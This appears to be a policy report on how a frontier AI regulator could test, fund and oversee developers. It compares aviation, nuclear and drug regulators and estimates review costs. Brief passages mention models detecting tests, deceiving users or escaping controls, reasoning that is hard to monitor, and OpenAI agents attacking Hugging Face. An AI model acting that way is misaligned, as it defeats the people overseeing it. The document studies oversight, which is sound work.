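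### Tests that nobody fully trusts

A regulator's power to block dangerous models depends on tests that can identify them, and the science of frontier testing is not yet settled. Models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate may be out of date once a developer changes the model, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and one is dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would block, on average, about two safe models and 0.9 dangerous ones a year, so about two-thirds of blocked models would be safe. A regulator might accept that ratio to prevent a catastrophe, but companies would have reason to contest nearly every refusal.

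This objection is strongest against MONITOR, which requires a decision on every release, and against the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan. The plan's voluntary first stage partly answers it by giving testers time to learn how often they are wrong. OpenAI's blueprint largely avoids the problem because an alarm would not block a release, even if it were correct.

### Secrets and political pressure

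A single testing body would see every leading developer's models before release. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expect it to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Its findings could also be dangerous, since a report on how a model breaks into a power grid would help an attacker. If intelligence agencies took over testing for this reason, the public would learn little from it. Dividing the work among several private verifiers would avoid putting every secret in one place, but each would need strong security.

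Allied governments may also hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

The removal of CAISI's director and the unexplained order against Anthropic make political misuse of a regulator a real concern. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would choose the official in charge, who would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term. Congress could not easily protect that official from being fired, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. An industry-funded body would be less subject to the president's influence but more subject to the companies' influence.

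Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that a model posed an imminent risk before the model could be suspended, and no other agency could suspend it. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as finding the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A judge would offer better protection against a political vendetta than an official who can act alone, but would probably be slower and would still have to rely on the same immature tests.

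### Entrenchment and delay

Large developers could use a body they fund to hinder competitors. Hassabis would have it test open models too, which compete directly with its funders' products. He also wants open-source AI representatives on its board, who could object to unfair tests, and would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies with billions in revenue, so it would do less to protect them from newcomers.

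Testing also takes time. Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart in September 2026, a shorter gap than Hassabis's 30-day review. Reviews can overlap only if the testers have enough staff and computers to work on several models at once. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July, David Sacks, a Trump technology adviser and former White House AI czar, blamed the push for government approval and said America was "tying itself in knots". One model is weak evidence for that, since the government had held back American models for only a few weeks.

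### The light-touch alternative

President Trump says the government already has adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies. On that view, the accord, voluntary testing and existing law are enough, and a new regulator would only slow American companies. Industry critics had also objected to the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

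Some bills would add a single duty without creating a regulator that can refuse a release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but developers would not need approval or have to fix anything the agency found (King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*). The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

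These duties are cheap and hard to object to. Warner's bill would also give an American agency a legal right to early access, which developers now grant voluntarily. But officials who found a dangerous model would have to rely on the same improvised powers they used in June.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups set a much higher minimum. They want the government to write binding safety standards, independent auditors to check every advanced model, and states to keep the right to go further. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. The original FRONTIER Act would not have met them because it overrode state laws.

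### The new Congress and the president's veto

None of these plans was law in early December 2026. Trump had not reviewed the Treasury proposal when it became public in July. The accord he signed in September creates no such body. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft remain company proposals.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. By 4 December he had not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though she said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, but its one Republican sponsor made it the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties. Schiff had introduced MONITOR in the Senate.

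Separate Senate talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not produced a law either. The senators had discussed making developers prove that they take reasonable care, letting the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors, and involving federal courts in any decision to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

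Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October. Under it, NIST would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

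A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes more likely but cannot create a regulator alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so dozens of Republicans would have to vote against the president.

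Trump could change his mind, as he did about reviewing models before release, particularly after another serious incident. Supporters could also add legislation creating a regulator to a larger bill he wants. Congressional committees don't need his signature to subpoena developers' records and question their executives under oath, which would give Congress some of the access CAISI lacks.

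## How aviation, nuclear and drug regulators gained or lost expertise

A frontier AI regulator would need people who can judge models that the developers know far better. American regulators of aircraft, nuclear power and medicines have faced the same problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on the manufacturers' engineers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed inspectors at power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired reviewers with money from drug companies.

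### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

A manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft in the United States until the FAA certifies the design. The agency lacks the staff to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated part of the work to engineers in the industry. Other countries do the same. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt directly with an FAA official. In 2005 it created a system, fully in place by 2009, that lets experienced manufacturers such as Boeing appoint and supervise the engineers. The engineers still act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

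The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that Boeing was supposed to certify well-understood, low-risk parts while the FAA focused on new or safety-critical ones. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The same sequence brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157 more.

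In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA initially kept the safety documents on MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in two fatal crashes, for its own review, but then delegated those too. A review by international aviation authorities concluded that the FAA's technical staff would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details of the system. But the responsible FAA office had only about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

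In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those employees said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some knew important safety information but did not pass it on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, an arrangement intended partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer. In at least two other cases, senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, a problem that hiring more engineers would not have solved.

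The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which blamed regulatory capture. According to HSToday, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a milder conclusion, that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but the process itself had limitations. That finding is also worrying, because it means an aircraft could satisfy the procedure and still crash twice within five months.

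The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended delegation to Congress in 2019, saying that "this is not self-certification" because the agency kept strict authority over the work (Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company*). From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year with one passenger death over the whole period, while manufacturers certified much of their own work. That record supports delegating routine work, but not delegating the review of a novel system that the regulator does not yet understand.

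After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished MAX needs. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations on certification and delegation. But in January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a MAX in flight, about two months after delivery. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) then examined how the FAA oversaw Boeing's production, and the Senate Commerce Committee called the findings concerning.

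In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. Boeing and the agency now issue certificates in alternating weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* (2025). The FAA (2025) says this frees its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they may learn more than from checking finished aircraft.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

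The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. An official history by the NRC, its successor as regulator, describes how utilities rushed to order reactors in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

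Manufacturers were also designing bigger reactors, of up to 1,000 megawatts, when operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less, a practice known as "design by extrapolation". Experts realised that if the core of such a large reactor melted, the containment building might not hold. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale.

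In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers simulated a loss of cooling water with a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result proved little about existing plants, but it cast doubt on the methods used to predict their behaviour. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The agency feared delays to licensing and a loss of support for the new type of reactor it was developing. It had already diverted money from safety research to that reactor.

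By 1974 both the AEC's critics and President Nixon wanted a change. The critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the law that split the AEC in October 1974, and the NRC opened three months later (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A separate agency for research and development took over the rest of the AEC's work.

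Independence did not immediately give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a good understanding of the plants it regulated. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC then created an office to study operating data from every plant, and tightened the training and licensing of operators.

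### Resident inspectors and licence fees

The NRC learns about daily operations from resident inspectors, who work at a plant full-time. The AEC began a pilot in 1974, and there were 20 such inspectors in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident sped up the expansion, and every operating site had resident inspectors by 1981, seven years after the pilot began, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

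The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They read the control room's logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear employees' safety concerns. Some previously worked in the nuclear industry or the Navy, and all must pass an examination by a qualification board. To protect their objectivity, the agency limits them to seven years at any one plant and discourages them from attending social events with the plant's employees.

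The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees for licence holders. A company cannot take its business to a more lenient regulator, so the conflict of interest is weaker than it was for credit-rating agencies. But fees can still put pressure on reviewers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that limits on the fees the agency can recover will enforce the deadline. The agency could then lose money if a reviewer needs more time to understand an unfamiliar design.

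### Did strict licensing stifle nuclear power?

The industry has complained about licensing since the 1960s, when one utility executive called it "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary defending the agency's recent shrinkage, gives a later example. The NRC expected a wave of applications in 2007 and grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010. It still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant, and most of the other applications came to nothing. In 2026, with far fewer people, it approved construction of a small reactor in 14 months.

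The dates suggest that regulators were only partly responsible for stopping the industry. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island led to stricter rules. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave more than 40 reactors full-power licences. Public opposition also mattered. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, 78% of Americans in one poll opposed building more reactors. Slow reviews did real harm, but so did the distrust that the AEC created when it hid its test results.

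The NRC is now losing expertise. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the agency lost about 500 staff, net of new hires, between July 2024 and June 2026, or about a sixth of its workforce. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. Congress gave the NRC three new powers to hire and reward people in 2024, but by July 2026 it had used only one, to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows" (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*). Most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety, according to Freedom Bunker.

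NRC officials also proposed cutting inspection hours at existing plants by 40%, without cutting the resident inspectors. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an official who argued that many of these inspections find little because plants have improved. An employee replied that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. A low number of findings is hard to interpret, since plants may be careful partly because they expect to be inspected.

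The NRC's independence is weakening too. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the White House budget office can now review the NRC's reactor safety rules, and that the president has directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress split the AEC largely to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating it.

### User fees at the Food and Drug Administration

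By 1992 the FDA had a large backlog of new medicines to review, and Congress worried about patients who could have benefited from them. It passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which made companies pay towards the review of their products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the agency could spend the fees only on drug review, and the fees had to add to existing funding, so that Congress could not replace public money with company money.

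Companies paid about $1 billion in fees in the programme's first ten years. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the fees let the FDA hire more reviewers and that new drugs reached patients faster. Olson, a Yale researcher, put the increase in speed at 50%. But Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reported on a study in the journal Health Affairs that found the programme itself had no effect on approval times. Approval times clearly fell after 1992, but comparing times before and after cannot show how much of the fall the fees caused.

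The money also caused problems within the agency. GAO found that a smaller share of funds was left for the FDA's other work, and that reviewers had heavier workloads, less training and higher turnover. When Congress renewed the law in 2002, it raised the fees from $700 million to about $1.2 billion over five years. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* reports that the new total included money to double the number of staff who review drugs after approval, to 200. In the previous ten years of speeding up approvals, the FDA had received no fee money to expand that staff.

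The evidence that user fees made drugs less safe is suggestive but weak. GAO reported a recent rise in the rate at which companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons, and the advocacy group Public Citizen blamed the fees in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*. Its 1998 survey of FDA reviewers also found that they had opposed 27 drugs approved in the previous three years. But withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can change the rate considerably, and reviewers may disagree with their managers however the agency is funded. Congress has also created other routes to faster approval since 1992, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of fees on later drugs.

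Independence is even harder to measure. The Health Affairs study found no sign that fees led the FDA to favour larger companies. But in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA for almost 20 years, calls it an institution "whose mission is to approve drugs and make industry happy". An agency could acquire that attitude without favouring any one company, because its budget and deadlines all concern approvals.

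| | Staff | Funding | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's delegation to Boeing | About 45 FAA staff for 1,500 Boeing designees | Boeing pays the designees | Four years from creation to full operation |
| NRC's resident inspectors | About 150 | Mostly fees from licence holders and applicants | Seven years from pilot to every operating site |
| FDA's drug review | 200 post-approval reviewers planned in 2002 | About $1 billion in fees in ten years, on top of public money | Ten years before the expansion of post-approval review |

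### Where the comparison with frontier AI holds

Design by extrapolation is the closest parallel to AI, because AI developers also build systems more powerful than any they have experience with and then find out how they behave, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The AEC's response to its cooling tests shows why a body that promotes an industry should not control the publication of safety results, and CAISI has a similar double role.

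The 737 MAX is a warning for any plan that relies on developers' own staff or on auditors they pay. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar work and keep the new work for itself. A frontier AI regulator following that principle could delegate much less, because a new model's dangerous abilities are often its new ones.

The NRC's practice of placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants may transfer best to frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act would similarly place evaluators inside companies, and there are only about five frontier developers. Even with 20 evaluators at each, the total would be about 100, fewer than the NRC has at its sites. The NRC's rules on inspectors' rotation and social contact would also be easy to copy.

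User fees could pay for expert staff. Under the 2002 renewal of the FDA's user-fee program, fees averaged about $240 million a year, 24 times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. But if Congress let an AI regulator spend such fees only on testing models before release, the regulator could repeat the FDA's early mistake and neglect both the models that companies use internally and any harm that appears after release.

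### Where it fails

Regulators of aircraft and medicines mostly know what they want to measure. An engineer can simulate a failed sensor, and a clinical trial can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. There is no settled test for whether a frontier AI model will deceive its users or escape its controls, and unlike a drug, a model may detect that it is being tested. Nuclear regulators were in a somewhat similar position in 1971. They responded with interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, to leave a safety margin while research continued. They could measure heat, but nobody has found an equally reliable quantity to limit in an AI model, and computing power is only a rough substitute.

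AI also changes much faster than aircraft or nuclear plants. The MAX was a variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so engineers had half a century of experience with most of it. The NRC needed seven years to put inspectors at every plant. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the rates the UN panel cited, it would double 12 times in those seven years, growing about 4,000-fold. Even the NRC's fast 14-month review would be far too slow for developers that release major models weeks apart.

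Supervising a few developers costs less than supervising many, but it gives each developer more influence over the regulator. The FAA had an office dedicated to overseeing Boeing, yet FAA managers sometimes put the company's interests ahead of their own experts' advice. A frontier AI regulator funded by five companies would depend heavily on each of them.

All three regulators can act after a product is in use. Aviation authorities grounded the MAX, the NRC can keep a reactor shut, and the FDA can press a company to withdraw a drug. A developer can likewise switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. But nobody can recall weights once they are published or stolen, so it would be too late if a regulator discovered the danger after release, as the FAA did with MCAS.

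## What institutional capacity for frontier AI would require

No institution in these cases could govern a frontier developer by itself. The table scores seven of them on the six measures. A 2 means the institution has roughly what overseeing frontier AI requires, a 1 means it has part of that, and a 0 means it has little or none. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would hide gaps on individual measures.

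| Institution | Legal authority | Access | Expertise | Money | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | 0: cannot compel a test | 1: early access, but not to Mythos 5.1 | 2: over 100 technical staff | 2: about £66 million a year | 1: publicly funded, but needs developers' goodwill | 2: usually tests before release |
| CAISI | 0: voluntary agreements | 1: early access by consent | 1: respected, but few staff | 0: $10 million a year | 0: White House removed its director | 2: retested Fable 5's safeguards within weeks |
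| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | 1: stopped two models on doubtful legal grounds | 1: Amazon's findings and CAISI's tests | 1: had CAISI, but gave it little say | –: a letter costs little | 0: answers to the president | 2: acted in three days |
| METR at OpenAI | 0: came by invitation | 1: OpenAI limited the dates and questions | 2: experienced evaluators | 1: three investigators and free model use | 1: took no fee, but needs future invitations | 2: reported in about five weeks |
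| California | 1: can sue, but needs a judge to restrain testing | 0: sees mainly what companies send | 0: few known AI specialists | 1: large agency with other priorities | 2: voters elect the attorney general | 1: sued after 18 weeks |
| EU AI Office | 2: Commission can fine developers and withdraw models | 1: legal right, but unfinished test environments | 1: about 38 people in its safety unit | 1: started with less than AISI | 1: part of a Commission that also promotes European AI | 0: only requests for information in four months |
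| Auditors under the White House accord | 0: no penalties | 1: promised, on each company's terms | –: not yet known | 2: companies pay | 0: companies choose them | 1: hired by December, with no date to finish |

AISI and METR have expertise but no authority. The EU AI Office has authority, but it has fewer technical staff than AISI and has moved slowly. The Commerce Department had some of both, since CAISI is part of it, but it acted without giving its own experts much say. No institution scores 2 on both authority and expertise, and none scores 2 on access.

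The institutions that acted quickly either had no power over the developer or, like the Commerce Department, used their power without giving reasons. Fair procedure takes time, so an adequate institution would need enough staff and clear enough rules to be both quick and fair.

### Access and the power to delay a release

An adequate institution would have a legal right to examine any frontier model as soon as its developer starts using it internally. A right that began shortly before release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The right would also have to cover versions without safeguards, records of what agents did, and any design feature that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. After an incident, the developer would have to preserve the model and let investigators question it.

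Developers could keep a register of the frontier models they use internally, with a short report on each. The institution could then choose which models to examine and would not need to test everything.

It would also need the power to delay a release. A law could allow a standard delay of 30 days, and a longer one only if the model met criteria that the institution had published in advance. One criterion might be that the model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. The institution would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a court that had to decide within, say, two weeks. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

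The criteria would go out of date quickly. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes controls that take effect automatically when a model passes a set threshold, and a review of the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the idea, but the pace of progress the UN panel cited supports frequent reviews. At that pace, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow three- to eight-fold between yearly reviews, and by about 35% to 70% between quarterly ones.

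Precise wording matters too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the White House accord with the agreements that companies sign with CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say they "believe" each of them "should" have four layers of control. They use the firmer "will" only to promise regular meetings.

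### Testers and secrets

The institution would need its own technical staff and computing power, so that it did not have to borrow either from the company it was reviewing. To attract that staff, it would have to pay more than ordinary civil service salaries and make hiring decisions within weeks. It would also need to accept former employees of developers, though it could bar them from reviewing their old employer's models for a year or two.

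Developers will resist giving access if their secrets might leak. Testers could reduce that danger by examining a model on the developer's servers, through a sealed connection, so the weights never leave. Each finding could have a classified version for officials and a public version with a fixed publication date. Without that date, officials could keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely by citing security.

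Government testers could also cause an accident, because they too run capable agents with reduced safeguards. According to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. A public laboratory should meet the same standard. That would make some tests less realistic, because deployed agents have internet access.

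### What it would cost to review every release

No public body has published an estimate of what it would take to review every frontier release within 30 days. A rough one is possible with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 30 | Six from each of five developers. Anthropic had four launches between April and September 2026 |
| Reviewers for each release | 12 | Three each on hacking and loss of control, two each on weapons and safeguards, an engineer and a team leader |
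| Support staff | One for every two reviewers | Security, legal and computing work |
| Yearly cost of each employee | $300,000 | Pay, benefits and secure offices |
| Computing for each review | $500,000 | A little more than the model use METR needed |
| Building new tests | $10 million a year | Fixed, however many models arrive |

Thirty reviews of 30 days each would take 900 team-days a year, so about 2.5 reviews would be in progress at once on average. But developers do not space out their launches evenly. If releases came at random, the number of reviews in progress would follow a Poisson distribution, and five teams would be enough about 96% of the time. On an average day, about half of the teams would be free to build new tests, train or take leave.

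Five teams of 12 reviewers, plus 30 support staff, would total 90 people and cost $27 million a year. Computing would add $15 million and new tests $10 million, for a total of $52 million.

The number of releases and the size of each team matter most, because they change both the staff and the budget. The next table varies them, with enough teams in each case to cover at least 95% of days:

| Releases a year | 6 reviewers each | 12 reviewers each | 24 reviewers each |
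|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (three teams) | 27 people, $26 million | 54 people, $34 million | 108 people, $50 million |
| 30 (five teams) | 45 people, $39 million | 90 people, $52 million | 180 people, $79 million |
| 60 (nine teams) | 81 people, $64 million | 162 people, $89 million | 324 people, $137 million |

The central estimate is about $870,000 per reviewer. This seems realistic, since AISI spends at most about $860,000 per member of technical staff, although its budget also pays for research. The estimate is probably low, because developers tend to launch models in response to one another, which would make peaks higher than random arrivals imply. Long tests of agents may also need far more computing, and every extra $1 million per review would add $30 million a year.

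CAISI's appropriation is about a fifth of the central estimate. Even the $20 million in the House bill would not pay for the cheapest version in the table, but the $100 million its sponsor has in mind would cover all but the most expensive.

These figures cover only releases. Supervising internal use as well, with 20 resident evaluators at each of five developers, would take another 100 evaluators and 50 support staff. That would add $45 million and bring the total to 240 people and $97 million.

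Either sum is tiny beside the industry's spending. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $52 million every 52 minutes. Finding the reviewers would be harder than finding the money. Sixty is more than half the number of technical staff at AISI, which has been recruiting since 2023.

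### Money that nobody can easily cut

A compulsory levy would be the simplest way to raise this money. Five developers sharing the $52 million equally would pay about $10 million each, which is 0.02% of a company's revenue if it makes $50 billion. The law would have to set the levy by formula and send the money straight to the institution, so that a developer could not reduce its payment after a bad review and a government could not cut the budget without passing a new law.

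In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argues that independence depends on legal and financial structures, and that relying on a single funder is dangerous even if the funder means well. He would combine several sources of money and protect each one. Meta, for example, put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Adding public money to the levy would make a regulator less dependent on five companies.

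A government can also redirect an institution without changing its budget. In 2026 NIST changed the scope of a consortium of about 280 organisations that it had set up to advise on AI measurement, and dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium's records had never been public, so outsiders could not tell what work the change affected. A statute that fixed an institution's purpose and required it to publish on set dates would make such changes harder to hide, but it could not stop a president from dismissing the institution's head.

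Private auditors need a similar separation from the companies that pay them. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, Congressman Ro Khanna wants the accord's auditors to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. A company could still choose a lenient auditor, but it could no longer keep a critical report from the agency.

### When prevention fails

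Tests and delays will not prevent every accident. If safeguards held for 99% of releases, and developers released 30 models a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 26% in a year and 78% over five years. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety frameworks contain a lot about preventing harm but very little about what everyone should do once it happens.

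Mengesha thinks companies neglect emergency preparation for economic reasons. A company that prepares to shut down a service or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. It also gives up some freedom by saying in advance what it will do. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

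Other fields have found partial solutions. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a time limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated federal agencies maintain permanent communication channels with companies in each critical industry.

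Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for frontier AI. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and run exercises. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when a trigger in its plan was met.

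Developers could promise in advance that, if AI agents break into a company and nobody knows whose they are, they will all search their own systems within 24 hours of an alert and pause any test that matches. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI, whose agents they were, stopped its tests on 19 July. A search within 24 hours might have ended the tests two days earlier. It might also have failed, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the agents' messages and misunderstood them.

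Mengesha admits that companies could file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, though exercises would expose some of these. He also admits that a registry could make everyone feel safer than they are, that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, and that the industry could influence its choice. He accepts that a registry without enforcement cannot guarantee anything, but argues that starting with an imperfect one is better than waiting for a perfect one. It could start with a few willing companies in one country, as long as other countries could connect their own registries to it later.

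Some elements of this capacity are already appearing. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Incident reports show officials what went wrong but do not determine who should act next.

### A body that studies governance itself

Governments have written many AI rules without learning which ones work. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the UN panel noted that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines exist, and that hardly anyone tests whether they succeed. A testing institute can show that a model is dangerous, but is not equipped to find out whether California's disclosure law makes developers more careful.

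Wallsten wants an independent research institution for such questions, with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year. He compares it to the RAND Corporation, the American think tank whose researchers helped develop ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability during the early Cold War. Those ideas gave governments a common language for nuclear agreements. The term "AI safety", by contrast, can mean research on a model's goals, tests for dangerous abilities, reliable engineering or the design of regulators, so people at the same summit may use it to discuss different problems.

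The scholars would study the behaviour of companies and governments, so they would not need access to unreleased models. They might ask whether countries could enforce an agreement by monitoring only chips and large training runs, or when a safety rule makes things worse by concentrating the industry. They would also investigate incidents, and they could publish unwelcome findings without losing access because they would not depend on a developer's permission.

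Wallsten would place the institution far from political capitals and outside any university, with an endowment its donors could not take back. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the institute still had outside funding. An endowment of $300 million would provide $12 million a year at a 4% annual return.

RAND is a mixed precedent, as Wallsten acknowledges. Its analysts assumed that people behave predictably and rationally, which contributed to serious mistakes in Vietnam, and they had great influence with little democratic oversight. They also took about 15 years to develop their main ideas. Frontier AI will advance too quickly for such a delay, and Wallsten cites the argument that an industry gains political power while regulators are still learning. The institution would therefore be more useful if it began by evaluating existing laws and incidents, and its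 work would not be a good reason for governments to postpone rules in the meantime.

### What no single state can do

A national regulator cannot inspect a laboratory abroad without the other government's consent, and it may not learn of an attack that starts there. States need one another for early warnings and for any joint slowdown.

The UN's scientific panel will publish its first full assessment in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Governments discuss policy separately in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the next chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek common ground on priorities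 before a UN review in September 2027. After the Geneva meeting, governments still disagreed on what AI governance should cover and which institutions it needs.

Secretary-General António Guterres wants the UN's AI panel to help governments move "from competing claims to shared facts" (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). That would be useful, because countries that disagree about the risks are unlikely to agree on rules. But the panel cannot make developers disclose anything. It also has to satisfy both scientists and governments, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance the two.

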